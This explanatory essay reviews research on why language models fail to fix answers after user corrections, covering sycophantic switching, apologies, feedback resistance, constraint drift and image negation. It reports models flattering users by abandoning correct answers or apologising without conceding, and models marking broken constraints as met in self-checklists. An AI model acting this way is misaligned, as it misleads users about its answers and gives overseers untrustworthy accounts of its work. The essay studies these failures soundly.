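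The last row of the table supports their conclusion better. When the model answered again from scratch, it fixed about 17% of its wrong answers, nearly three times as many as when it was told it was wrong. If it had responded to the complaint by solving the problem again, it should have fixed about as many then too. It seems instead to have looked for some other answer. The same row shows that many of the correct answers were unstable to begin with, since the model got a quarter or more of them wrong when it answered again without any complaint.

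Complaints reduced accuracy much more after preference optimisation. Compared with a neutral review, telling the model that it was wrong lowered accuracy by 3.7 percentage points after stage 1, 4.1 after stage 2 and 9.2 after stage 3. The model lost more after stage 3 than after stage 1 mainly because its initial accuracy had risen from 29% to 42%, which gave it more correct answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to fix. The abandonment and rescue rates were almost the same after both stages, so the comparison with stage 1 is misleading as evidence of the growing fragility that Aneesh and colleagues describe.

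The model's initial accuracy in stage 3 was 39%, similar to stage 2, but its abandonment rate rose by half, from 21.5% to 32.3%. Sycophantic raters cannot have caused this rise, because stage 3 used no raters and no complaints. A program decided which answer in each pair was better. Aneesh and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the rise may be particular to that training run.

### What a complaint is worth as evidence

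An ideal model would have ignored the feedback in this experiment, because the researchers sent it whether the answer was right or wrong. But a real user's complaint is evidence of an error if users object more often to wrong answers than to right ones, and a larger difference makes the evidence stronger.

Suppose that an answer is 90% likely to be right, and that users object to 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 100 are wrong and draw 80 objections, while 900 are right and draw 90. An objection is therefore justified in 80 cases out of 170. Bayes' rule gives the same result:

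$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{objection}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.08}{0.17} \approx 47\%$$

The objection raises the chance that the answer is wrong from 10% to 47%, which is useful information that the model shouldn't ignore. But the answer is still slightly more likely to be right than wrong, so a model that always changes its answer will replace more right answers than wrong ones. The model should therefore check the answer before changing it.

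The objection rates in this example are invented, and real ones can be much less informative. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, examined logged conversations in which an assistant disputed something the user had said. Among users who replied, 19.3% pushed back when a language model judged the assistant to be right, and 23.8% when it judged the assistant to be wrong. At those rates, if an answer is 90% likely to be right, an objection raises the chance of an error from 10% to only 12%. When a different model judged a smaller sample, the rates were about 14% and 27%, which would raise the chance of an error to about 18%.

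These users were defending their own opinions. Someone looking at a chart whose axis starts at 50 can see the fault directly, so their complaint is much stronger evidence. A model therefore has to consider what the user can know, as well as how often users are right in general.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, compared models with an ideal Bayesian reasoner. The models chose between two possible latitudes for a city, then received advice that supposedly came from another language model with a stated accuracy. If a model is 75% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, the model's confidence should fall to 56% by Bayes' rule, and it should keep its answer. The study found that models reacted too strongly to advice that contradicted them, compared with advice that agreed with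 them.

This overreaction occurred without an unhappy user, since the contradiction came from a fictional machine in neutral language. This suggests that contradiction alone can cause it. Gemma 3 12B, the main model in the study, also showed an opposite bias toward keeping its earlier answer. It changed that answer in 13% of cases when the answer was visible and in 33% when the researchers had hidden it. That fits the evidence that leaving old drafts in a conversation hinders a model.

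### Upset users and calm users

An experiment has to vary the user's mood while keeping the question and the answer the same to isolate displeasure. Aamir and Bin Adil did this with trivia questions and two very small models in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026). In the calm version, the user doubted the answer and asked whether the model was sure. In the emotional version, the user said "That answer really upsets me", added that they had expected something else, and asked the model to think again.

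| Model | Switched to a wrong answer after calm doubt | Switched to a wrong answer after an upset reply |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 49.7% | 37.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 37.8% | 52.4% |

The percentages refer to answers that were correct at first. Displeasure made Llama more likely to give in, as the view predicts, but made Qwen less likely to do so. Aamir and Bin Adil suggest that training rewarded the two models for deferring to different kinds of message, though they did not test this. Both models were too easily swayed. Averaged over four kinds of complaint, they replaced more than 40% of their correct answers with wrong ones and corrected only 12% to 14% of their wrong answers.

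*Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (2026) also found that all eight voice assistants it tested performed about as well when the user's words expressed frustration as when they didn't. However, the frustration was mild, and each task was a single request, so users were not complaining about an answer the assistant had just given, which is when appeasement would matter.

Small changes in wording can also distort the measurements. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), models withdrew their answers in 0.9% of cases under one phrasing of a complaint, but seemed to do so in 25% to 30% under other phrasings that applied the same kind of pressure. Depending on the model, between half and nearly all of the apparent withdrawals were objections to the complaint itself. For instance, when a user claimed that the model's friends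 disagreed, the model replied that it had no friends, and a grader counted this as giving up the answer. Published withdrawal rates may therefore be too high if no one has read the replies.

### Apologies that concede nothing

Displeasure has a clearer effect on a model's tone. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) challenged 14 models on facts, explanations and advice, and collected 32,340 replies. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. A language model labelled whether each reply kept the original claim and, separately, whether it apologised.

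About a third of the replies contained an apology. Of these, 58.7% kept the original claim, compared with 68.1% of the replies without an apology, so an apology was a poor sign that the model had changed its claim. Apologies became more common as the challenges became harsher, rising from 22.5% after mild ones ("I don't think that's quite right") to 42.4% after strong ones ("That's completely false"). The displeasure view predicts this pattern, at least for apologies.

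For the factual questions, keeping the claim was usually right, because about 96% of the first answers were correct. But "You're right, I apologise" suggests a concession that the model hasn't made, and a user might reasonably assume that the model has found and fixed a mistake. When the complaint is justified, the same habit leads the model to apologise instead of fixing the error. Alnasser and colleagues could not measure how often this happened with explanations and advice, which have no single correct answer to check against.

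Some of their challenges attacked the model's standing without identifying anything wrong in the answer. Telling a model that it was not qualified to advise lowered the share of replies that kept their advice by 6.7 percentage points, more than any other challenge to advice. Asking about the basis for the advice raised the share by 9.4 points. A model that responded only to evidence about its answer would have little reason to react this way, although retreating from medical or legal advice can be sensible anyway. The models differed widely. The challenge to qualifications lowered Qwen2.5 72B's share by 26 points but slightly raised Claude Opus 4.6's.

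### GPT-4o and Claude under the same questions

Lachenmaier and colleagues found that models don't all fail in the same direction, so displeasure doesn't have a uniform effect. In their maths experiment, GPT-4o mostly kept its answers to solvable problems, right or wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept its correct answers nearly as consistently (98%), but it kept only 57% to 59% of its wrong ones. It replaced wrong answers with new wrong ones (20% to 29% of cases) more often than it corrected them (12% to 24%).

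Lachenmaier and colleagues also used 2,600 problems that had no solution, for example because a necessary fact was missing. The right response was to say so, which GPT-4o and Claude both did in about 40% of cases at first. When the user then asked whether it was sure, GPT-4o kept about three quarters of its wrong answers. Claude corrected between 34% and 46% of its own, but how often it did so depended on the complaint. When the user instead suggested a wrong number ("Shouldn't it be 36?"), Claude corrected only 13% of its wrong answers. It answered 36 more than 1,100 times, about 200 times as often as when the user hadn't mentioned the number. GPT-4o gave that answer hardly more often than before.

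Claude's willingness to reconsider therefore made it both easier to correct and easier to mislead. It almost never gave up a correct answer to a solvable problem, so general deference to users doesn't explain its behaviour. It followed the user's suggestion mainly on problems that had no correct numerical answer.

The distilled DeepSeek model's results in the same study show how much the net effect depends on initial accuracy. On 100 solvable problems, it would get about 95 right at first. When asked "Are you sure?", it would then change about 41 right answers to wrong ones and about 3 wrong answers to right ones. On 100 unsolvable problems, it would get only 18 right at first, and the same question would lead it to lose about 2 right answers and gain roughly 40. Expressing doubt may also help on unsolvable problems because a more hesitant model is more likely to say that a problem can't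 be solved, which is correct here.

### Room to reconsider

A complaint can prompt a real check only if the model has a chance to do one. Lee tested this by limiting the length of the reply. Four small open models answered multiple-choice questions, and the user replied to every answer with the same challenge Sharma and colleagues used. The model could then write up to a fixed number of tokens before Lee read its final choice. The table shows three pairs of runs, with questions from MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and ARC (school science).

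| Model and questions | Longest reply, in tokens | Right at first | Abandonment rate | Rescue rate | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, MMLU | 96 | 65.8% | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3 4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 66.0% | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3 8B, MMLU | 96 | 70.2% | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 70.5% | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| Qwen3 4B, ARC | 96 | 85.9% | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 |
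| Qwen3 4B, ARC | 1,024 | 85.9% | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 |

The complaint left accuracy about the same or slightly lower when replies were short, but raised it in all three cases when they were long. The abandonment rate changed by at most about 5 points, while the rescue rate rose by 21 to 31 points.

Guessing cannot explain the higher rescue rates. Each question had four options, so a model that switched every wrong answer to another option at random would rescue only a third of them. The Qwen models rescued at least 43% of their wrong answers while abandoning at most 14% of their correct ones. They must have used the extra text to work out which answers were wrong. A model that merely gave way to pressure would not be so selective.

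However, the complaint itself may explain less of the gain in accuracy. Lee read each model's first answer before it had written any reasoning, so the long reply was its first chance to reason about the question. A neutral request to reason step by step might have raised accuracy just as much, or more, but Lee did not test one. Pressure does seem to explain some of the cases where models still abandoned correct answers. Even with long replies, Qwen3 4B gave up 11% of the correct answers in which it had been at least 90% confident.

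In the fourth model, OLMo 2 7B, conceding was again a poor sign of whether the model would change its answer. On MMLU, it opened 80% of its long replies by agreeing with the user or apologising, but abandoned only 20% of its correct answers. On ARC, its initial accuracy of 77% was above its break-even point of 74%, so it lost about one point of accuracy overall, a loss small enough to be due to chance.

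Lee also tried to make the models less sycophantic by altering their internal activations. In Qwen3 4B, answering without reasoning, this reduced the abandonment rate from 6.1% to zero. It also reduced the rescue rate from 13.8% to 1.5%, so accuracy stayed the same. The altered model rarely changed its answers, right or wrong, which is a risk for any attempt to train sycophancy away. When the models could reason, the two tendencies separated. An internal signal that distinguished the wrong answers a model would correct from those it would keep no longer helped to predict which correct answers it would abandon.

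Allowing longer replies is not enough on its own, as Resonance-8B shows. Aneesh and colleagues built it from Qwen3 8B, one of the models Lee tested, and allowed it up to 8,192 tokens per reply, but it corrected only 6% of its wrong answers. This result is not directly comparable with Lee's, because the chemistry questions were harder and had no list of options, and the complaint was worded differently. Training had also changed how the model reasoned. Before training, all of its written reasoning contained phrases such as "wait" or "let me reconsider". After the first stage, only 13% did, similar to the explanations it had learned from. When told that it was wrong, the model used such phrases several times as often as after a neutral review, but it found no more right answers than it would have by starting again.

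Aneesh and colleagues suspect that the model has not learned when and how to revise an answer. If they are right, it would fail even when the user complained politely. Displeasure also doesn't explain why some models resist feedback that is correct and specific.

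## The view that the model understands but cannot carry out the repair

On the third view, the model understands the correction and isn't merely placating the user, but fails to apply it when producing a new output. For example, it understands that the axis should start at zero but still produces the wrong chart. A participant in *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of how people give feedback to chatbots, said that after a repeated prompt the model "apologized but repeats the same answer". This fits the third view, though appeasement could also explain it.

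A model could fail in this way for two reasons. It may lack the skill, as when a user asks it to multiply numbers that are too long for it. Or it may have the skill but be unable to use it while its old answer is in the conversation. Either way, it would probably be able to say what the user wants changed, but would keep failing even when the feedback is correct, specific and polite.

### Feedback from a model that knows the answer

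In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models feedback that was as close to ideal as they could make it. A solver model attempted a problem. If it failed, a second model wrote feedback after seeing the correct answer, all the earlier attempts and, where the dataset had one, a worked solution. The second model was allowed to explain the mistake but not reveal the answer, and software masked the answer if the feedback included it anyway. The solver then saw the whole history and tried again, for up to ten rounds. Because the feedback addressed faults in earlier answers, the experiment measures how models respond to corrections, not to new requirements.

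The nine tasks covered competition maths, long multiplication in base 10 and base 16, trivia, and multiple-choice exams in science and other subjects. The solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 with and without extended thinking. Their accuracy rose over the rounds, then levelled off with errors remaining.

Feedback raised Llama 3.3's accuracy from 3% to 81% on graduate science questions that it had got right in fewer than 10% of 100 sample answers. But each question had only four options, so a model that never repeated a rejected option would have got every question right by its fourth attempt. On the remaining 19%, Llama almost certainly repeated an answer that the feedback had already rejected.

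Jiang and colleagues used another model, o4-mini, to classify why Claude 3.7 failed on the problems it never solved. Depending on the task and the version of Claude, o4-mini attributed 63% to 100% of these failures to *feedback resistance*, meaning that Claude did not follow valid feedback, and up to 31% to poor feedback. Human annotators agreed with o4-mini's labels in 96% of the cases they checked.

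The label describes what the model did without explaining why. A model that misread the feedback gets the same label as one that understood it and failed to apply it. Some resistance may also be justified. In one of the paper's examples, Llama 4 Scout was asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, also known as the Green Revolution. It answered wheat and kept that answer after vague feedback hinting at another cereal. But most histories begin the Green Revolution with wheat, so the answer key may have been wrong.

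Jiang and colleagues also tried to stop the two Llama 4 models from repeating their earlier answers. Making the output more random in each round produced more varied answers but hardly more correct ones. In a second method, which worked better, the model wrote 25 answers, and the software discarded any that repeated an earlier wrong answer, then picked one of the rest at random. Accuracy rose on every kind of task but still fell short of the researchers' target. On multiple-choice questions, part of this gain came from the software ruling out options, which the model could have done itself.

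Confidence helped to predict which answers would resist. The published version of the paper measures it with *semantic entropy*, which reflects how much a model's answers differ in meaning when it answers the same question repeatedly:

$$H = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\log p(c)$$

Here $p(c)$ is the share of answers with meaning $c$. If every answer means the same thing, $H$ is zero and the model is as confident as it can be. Answers with low entropy were the hardest to correct. The average probability of the words in an answer, a cruder measure of confidence, did not consistently predict resistance to correction.

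A simple lack of skill doesn't fit all of these results. Llama 4 Scout improved more on six-digit multiplication than on five-digit multiplication, even though six-digit problems are harder. The three Llama models also tended to fail on different questions. Of the five-digit problems that at least one of them never solved, fewer than 1% were never solved by any of the three. If the problems had simply been too hard, the models should have failed on more of the same ones.

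### Why a rejected answer comes back

A model may repeat a rejected answer because the answer is still in the conversation for it to copy. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured this in six very small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Each model saw a software command that had failed, followed by the error message. Gumaan compared the probability of the model writing the same command before and after this record appeared:

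$$G = \log \pi(a \mid C) - \log \pi(a \mid C \oplus (a, o))$$

$C$ is the conversation before the attempt, $a$ the failed command, $o$ the error message, and $\pi$ the probability that the model assigns. The symbol $\oplus$ means that the software adds the command and the message to the conversation. $G$ would be positive if models learned from the error, but it was negative for all six models. When the models had a choice of four commands, the average probability of the failed one rose from 6% to 54%.

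Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that reported neither success nor failure. The command's presence alone accounted for 83% of the effect. In a second test with faulty Python programs, the error message made the models slightly less likely to repeat the program, but the tendency to copy it was many times stronger. A model can therefore repeat an error even when it has registered it.

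Replacing the failed command with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect. Telling the model not to repeat itself did not help. Deleting both the command and the error message made exact repetition 2.6 times as common, because the model was back in the situation that had produced the mistake. The effect was weaker in the larger model of each family, so these figures are weak evidence of how often a large chat model copies its old answers.

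### Newer models

The strongest solver Jiang and colleagues tested was Claude 3.7, and the closest tests of newer models use different problems and feedback. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) tested GPT-5 and three Gemini 2.5 models on hard maths, coding and reasoning problems, with several rounds of feedback from a teacher model. All four still left many problems unsolved.

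*Seq@K* (Yen, Yang et al., 2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7, with feedback after each failed attempt. A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, then graded 842 revisions and found that 44% addressed all of the feedback, 34% addressed some and 22% addressed none. On coding problems, Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted an identical program in 48% of its revisions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never did. Many revisions that addressed every point still failed because they broke a requirement that the previous attempt had met, which fits the third view.

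But inability doesn't explain all of the failures. In one task, GPT-5.2 played an adviser on side jobs whose instructions required it to decline other topics. It answered an off-topic question about whether AI makes painting irrelevant, and the feedback was that it should have declined. In each revision, GPT-5.2 still argued about the question and just recommended a different side job, such as pet portraits instead of live event painting. GPT-5.2 can write a refusal, so it more likely misread the complaint.

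Many other failures came from a lack of information. On a set of specialist reasoning tasks, five models repaired 34% of the requirements they had missed when told only that they had failed. This was no better than several separate attempts with no feedback, which repaired 37%. When the feedback came from a critic that knew the grading criteria, the models repaired 74%, so they could make most of the changes once they were told what was wrong.

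### Restating a constraint while breaking it

If models can state a requirement correctly and still break it, forgetting is an unlikely explanation. Kruthof (2026) tested this in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* with a benchmark called DriftBench. Each of its 38 briefs asks for a research proposal that meets five to eight hard constraints, such as a budget limit or a minimum sample. The user then presses for improvements with messages like "Make it more novel" and "Add one more component". Because these messages make new requests rather than complaints, DriftBench tests whether models preserve old requirements but doesn't test whether they repair errors.

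After each of the first five messages, the software prompted the model in a separate branch of the conversation to restate the objective, constraints and forbidden moves. This answer did not enter the main conversation. Kruthof's *knows-but-violates* rate is the share of conversations in which the model restated the brief with at least 80% accuracy but its final proposal did not fully satisfy the constraints. The published data cover 2,146 runs, and the analysis uses 2,116 after dropping runs left over from an abandoned pilot.

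Restatements were 97% accurate on average, and every one that the output limit had not cut short passed the 80% threshold. The proposals did much worse. The table shows the knows-but-violates rate, as judged by two models, for conversations in which users pressed the model.

| Model | Judged by Claude Opus 4.6 | Judged by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.8% | 68.4% |
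| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 55.4% | 95.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 96.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.4% | 96.1% |

The rate depends heavily on the judge, and it includes mild cases. According to Opus, 91% of the offending proposals only stretched a constraint or handled it ambiguously. Human raters were stricter than the judge, finding an outright violation in 15 of 41 proposals written under pressure, compared with 2 of 26 written in a single reply. So the rise under pressure seems real, though its size is uncertain.

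Reminders helped only some models. When the software had the models go over the brief again mid-conversation, Qwen's rate fell from 55% to 36%, but Llama's barely moved, from 93% to 92%. Under pressure, models broke or stretched 26% of resource limits but only 4% of prohibitions. Adding a component to a study uses money and time, so a model has to recalculate the whole plan to stay within a budget, but it can obey a prohibition by leaving something out. This contrast favours the third view, although the briefs contained only seven resource limits.

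### A consistent record and an answer that breaks it

Kawada (2026), in *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning*, used 816 test problems that a program can check exactly. They involve scheduling events, seating guests or solving logic grids. The user adds one to three constraints per message over four to ten messages, and the model gives a complete new answer each time. Software outside the model keeps a *ledger*, a list of the constraints extracted from the conversation, and a logic solver checks it at every turn.

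Kawada separates two failures. Let $L_t$ be the ledger after turn $t$, and let $\Phi(A_t)$ be the model's answer written as constraints. A set of constraints is SAT if some arrangement meets all of them and UNSAT if none does.

$$\text{contradiction: } \mathrm{UNSAT}(L_t) \qquad\qquad \text{drift: } \mathrm{SAT}(L_t) \text{ and } \mathrm{UNSAT}(L_t \cup \Phi(A_t))$$

Suppose the ledger records that Bob works on either Tuesday or Wednesday, and that he doesn't work on Tuesday. The ledger is consistent, because Bob can work on Wednesday. If the model puts him on Tuesday, its answer violates a consistent ledger, which is drift. If the software had also wrongly recorded that Bob can't work on Wednesday, the ledger would be contradictory, and no answer could satisfy it.

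For a contradiction, Kawada's repair method shows the model a minimal set of clashing constraints, meaning that removing any one of them would end the clash. In the example, that set is all three statements about Bob. For drift, the model receives only a general message that its answer conflicts with the ledger. The model gets up to two more attempts. The next table compares this method with the best alternative for each model.

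| Model | Correct answers, best alternative | Correct answers, with repair | Remaining errors: drift | Remaining errors: contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 28.2% | 30.0% | 3,970 | 0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 31.4% | 38.2% | 3,438 | 66 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 53.7% | 68.7% | 1,774 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 54.0% | 62.7% | 2,115 | 2 |

Drift accounts for 98% to 100% of the remaining errors, and Kawada concludes that models stop contradicting themselves but keep forgetting earlier commitments. The figures don't show that repair caused this pattern, because contradictory ledgers were rare from the start. Every problem has a solution at every turn, so the ledger can become contradictory only if the software records something wrongly. Across all attempts with Qwen3 8B, the solver found one contradictory ledger and more than 12,000 answers that violated a consistent ledger.

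"Forgetting" is also a doubtful description, because the repair prompt included the ledger. A steady rate of small errors could explain much of the decline over a conversation. With repair, gpt-oss-120b fell from 93% correct at the first turn to 40% at the tenth, when a problem has about 17 constraints. If a model met each constraint 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet two constraints 90% of the time and all 17 42% of the time ($0.95^{17} \approx 0.42$).

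The results do support the third view in another way. Software checked each answer against all the constraints recorded so far and gave the model feedback. After a retry, Qwen3 8B was right in 66% of the cases where it had left someone or something out, but in only 4% of those where it had broken a recorded constraint. Filling a gap is a local change, while moving one guest can force the model to rearrange the whole table. With repair, gpt-oss-120b solved 87% of scheduling turns but only 36% of seating turns. However, the feedback on broken constraints did not identify which constraint was broken, so the 4% rate may partly reflect vague feedback rather than a poor ability to repair.

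### Whether restating a correction shows understanding

The third view depends on the inference that a model understands what it can restate. In DriftBench, a model could pass the restatement test by copying the brief, which was still in the conversation. A model that misunderstands what must change can likewise repeat "the axis should start at zero" and then change the lowest label from 50 to 0 without redrawing the bars.

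*Feedback Friction* contains a clear case. The problem was to find the probability that a random point in a rectangle is closer to the centre than to any corner. Llama 4 Scout answered 1/4 because it assumed that the points nearer the centre form a smaller rectangle with sides half as long. The feedback explained that the boundary with each corner is the perpendicular bisector of the line from the centre to that corner, and that this bisector usually slants. When asked whether its understanding had changed, the model said yes and described the slanting boundary correctly. It then claimed that the bisectors enclose a square and answered 1/4 again.

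The correct solution needs only one more step. The rectangle can be divided into four equal quarters, each with the centre at one corner and one of the original corners opposite. The bisector passes through the middle of each quarter, and any straight line through the middle of a rectangle halves its area, so half of every quarter is closer to the centre and the answer is 1/2. Llama had the right fact but not its consequence for the drawing. That could be incomplete understanding or failed execution, and the restatement doesn't show which.

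DriftBench has a similar problem. It instructed models to include a checklist of constraints with the final proposal. The checklists from five commercial models included 229 constraints that the judge considered stretched or broken. The models marked 223 of these as met and flagged none as broken. A model that knew it was exceeding a budget might be expected to say so occasionally. The checklists suggest that the models often knew the rule but didn't recognise that the proposal broke it, so "knows but violates" is too strong a name.

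In a stricter test, the model would have to use the correction before making the repair. For the chart, the model could state the correct bar heights (60 and 90 units) or pick the repaired chart from several that all have a zero on the axis. If it passed and still drew the wrong chart, it would be much more likely that it had failed in execution.

### What each view predicts

The three views make different predictions about what happens when the conversation changes but the information in the correction stays the same. In the first row of the table, the user opens a new chat and pastes in the original request, the faulty draft and the correction. In the second, the old conversation continues, but a short description of the error replaces the draft. In the third, only the tone changes.

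| Change | Model misreads the correction | Model responds to displeasure | Model cannot carry out the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh conversation | More repairs, because the old interpretation is gone | More repairs, if the user presents the draft as someone else's | Little change, because the draft is still there and the task is as hard |
| Faulty draft removed | More repairs if the draft carried the misreading, but fewer if the correction is unclear without it | Little change, because the user is still unhappy | More repairs if the model was copying, no change if it lacks the skill |
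| Neutral tone | Little change | Fewer apologies and needless changes, more repairs | Little change |

Existing experiments cover parts of this table, but they usually change several things at once. The models Laban and colleagues tested did much better with a complete request in a new conversation than with a full restatement in the old one, but the new conversation also removed the drafts. The chemistry model Aneesh and colleagues tested fixed more errors when it started again than when it was told it was wrong, but starting again also removed the correction.

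Evidence on removing the draft is mixed. It helped Gumaan's small models, as long as a description of the error remained, and Choi and colleagues' in-place edits also worked better than messages. But when Yen and colleagues replaced earlier attempts with a summary, success hardly changed on coding problems and fell by 14 percentage points on health questions. Removing a draft can make a repair harder because it also removes correct material that the model needs to keep.

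Aamir and Bin Adil found that an upset user had opposite effects on two small models, but they measured how often the models abandoned correct answers, not how well they repaired wrong ones. In *Feedback Friction*, the solvers kept some of their wrong answers even though the feedback was explanatory and showed no displeasure, so a repair can fail without an unhappy user.

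## Images: whether the complaint is misread or the edit cannot be made

A text model both reads the correction and writes the new answer, so a misunderstanding and a failed repair can look the same from outside. In many image tools, a language model reads the conversation and writes an instruction, and a separate image model draws from it. When the instruction is available, it shows how the language model understood the complaint, which helps show where a repair went wrong.

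### From a complaint to a new picture

Suppose a user asks for a picture of a desk by a window with an open notebook on it. The picture comes back with a lamp on the desk, and the user writes, "Why is there a lamp?" Several things then have to go right:

1. **Interpretation.** The language model has to recognise that the user probably wants the lamp gone. It may instead answer the question literally and explain that a lamp makes the scene cosier, or decide that the lamp is in the wrong place and move it.
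2. **Instruction.** The language model writes text for the image model. It might write "remove the lamp", "a desk by a window without a lamp", or a new description that doesn't mention lamps. If it rewrites the description, it may forget the notebook.
3. **Redrawing or editing.** A redraw starts again from the text, so the desk and window will probably change too. An edit starts from the existing picture.
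4. **Drawing.** Many image models begin with random noise and turn it into a picture step by step, guided by a numerical encoding of the text. An editing model also receives the old picture. Either may draw the lamp anyway, or remove it but leave its pool of light on the desk.
5. **Checking.** Some systems have another model compare the new picture with the request. That model may overlook the lamp.

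*IMAGAgent* (Shen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system with most of these steps. A planner that can see the picture breaks the request into single changes, and an agent chooses tools for each change, such as one that finds objects and one that edits them. Three vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, then score the result out of 10. If the average score is too low, the system tries again using their criticism. If it runs out of attempts, it keeps the highest-scoring picture and moves on, so it can return a picture that these models marked as faulty.

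Image models also differ in how much of the conversation they can use. *MTEdit* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested some models that can draw on earlier pictures and instructions, including Google's Nano Banana Pro and OpenAI's GPT Image 2, and others, such as Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, that receive only the latest picture and the current instruction. If one of these more limited models received "Why is there a lamp?", nothing in its input would show that the user never asked for one. The user or a language model first has to turn the complaint into "remove the lamp".

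Suppose a user complains that an image of a room has a lamp in it. A language model that responds by moving the lamp has misread the complaint. One that apologises and redraws the room in another style may be appeasing the user. If the model writes "remove the lamp" and the lamp stays, it understood the complaint, but the system failed to make the edit. Failures in wording that instruction are harder to classify, because a language model can understand the complaint and still choose words that the image model handles badly.

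### Drawing what the prompt rules out

"A desk without a lamp" is a useful instruction only if the image model can follow a negation. Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026) tested this in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* with T2I-NSI, a benchmark of 759,869 prompt pairs. In one pair, the first prompt puts an ambulance on a rural highway and the second asks for the highway without an ambulance. Three open models each generated images for about 152,000 pairs, and three commercial models for 228 to 1,200 pairs each.

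Three other models then looked at each picture and estimated, from 0 to 1, how likely it was to show the ambulance. The benchmark takes the median of these estimates and calculates a *negation sensitivity index*:

$$\mathrm{NSI} = R^{+} - R^{-}$$

$R^{+}$ is the estimate for the picture that should show the ambulance, and $R^{-}$ is the estimate for the picture that shouldn't. A generator that always follows the prompt would score 1, while one that draws an ambulance both times would score about 0.

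| Generator | Prompt pairs | NSI | Clearly present in both pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 1,200 | 0.093 | 11.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 717 | 0.090 | 7.7% |
| FLUX.2 | 151,970 | 0.038 | 15.5% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 151,970 | 0.031 | 13.0% |
| Midjourney v7 | 228 | 0.027 | 19.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 151,970 | 0.020 | 16.9% |

The commercial models generated images from different prompts, and all of Midjourney's used explicit negations such as "no streetlights". The open models averaged 0.027 on the prompts given to GPT-Image-1.5, so GPT-Image-1.5's lead didn't come from easier prompts.

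The index probably makes the generators look less sensitive to negation than they are. For the open models, two of the three checking models gave the paired pictures estimates that differed by about 0.01 or less on average. The third model's estimates differed by 0.09 to 0.16, but a median tends to follow the two that agree. Human judgments are more informative. Annotators examined 600 pairs of pictures by FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-2512 and still saw the forbidden content in 87.3% of the pictures that should have lacked it. The benchmark does not cover OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 or Google's Nano Banana Pro, which are newer than those companies' models in the table.

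Gautam and colleagues stress that generators almost never *invert* a negation, which they define as omitting a concept when the prompt asks for it and including it when the prompt forbids it. The three open models did this in 5 of about 456,000 cases. Generators could still often miss the negation, because one that overlooked the word "without" would draw the object both times, which doesn't count as an inversion.

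*NEGT2IBENCH* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) tests a different kind of negation. Its prompts rule out a colour, a material or a relation between objects, but the objects must still appear, as in "a non-red cup". Eleven open models generated four pictures for each of 4,800 prompts, and software checked each requirement separately.

Nine of the eleven models did worse on prompts with a single negated statement than on prompts with a single positive one. FLUX.2-klein-9B fell from 73% to 29%, while Janus-Pro-7B stayed at 55%. Of all the statements that failed, 41.5% failed because the picture showed what the prompt had ruled out. The drop in accuracy depended heavily on the kind of statement. Accuracy on colours fell from 85% to 31%, but accuracy on whether two objects were near or far apart fell only from 46% to 43%.

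Elfatairy and colleagues also tested whether the problem lies in how the text is encoded. They replaced the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older generator, with one that other researchers had trained to recognise negation. Overall accuracy rose only from 14.5% to 14.9%. The two versions ran with different guidance settings, so this is a rough test, but it suggests that a better encoding of "not red" helps little if the part of the model that draws the picture can't use it.

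These results are hard to assign to one view because the classification depends on which part of the system one considers. A generator that draws a lamp for "a desk without a lamp" can presumably draw a desk with no lamp when the prompt doesn't mention lamps, so its failure resembles a misreading. But if a language model correctly understood the user's complaint and then wrote that prompt, the system as a whole understood the complaint but couldn't make the edit.

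### How naming the lamp can bring it back

A complaint usually names the thing the user doesn't want. The original request for a desk and a notebook didn't contain the word "lamp". If the language model responds to the complaint by adding "no lamp" to the description, the word appears in the image model's prompt for the first time, and the image model may draw a lamp because of it. This is an inference, since neither negation benchmark starts from a complaint.

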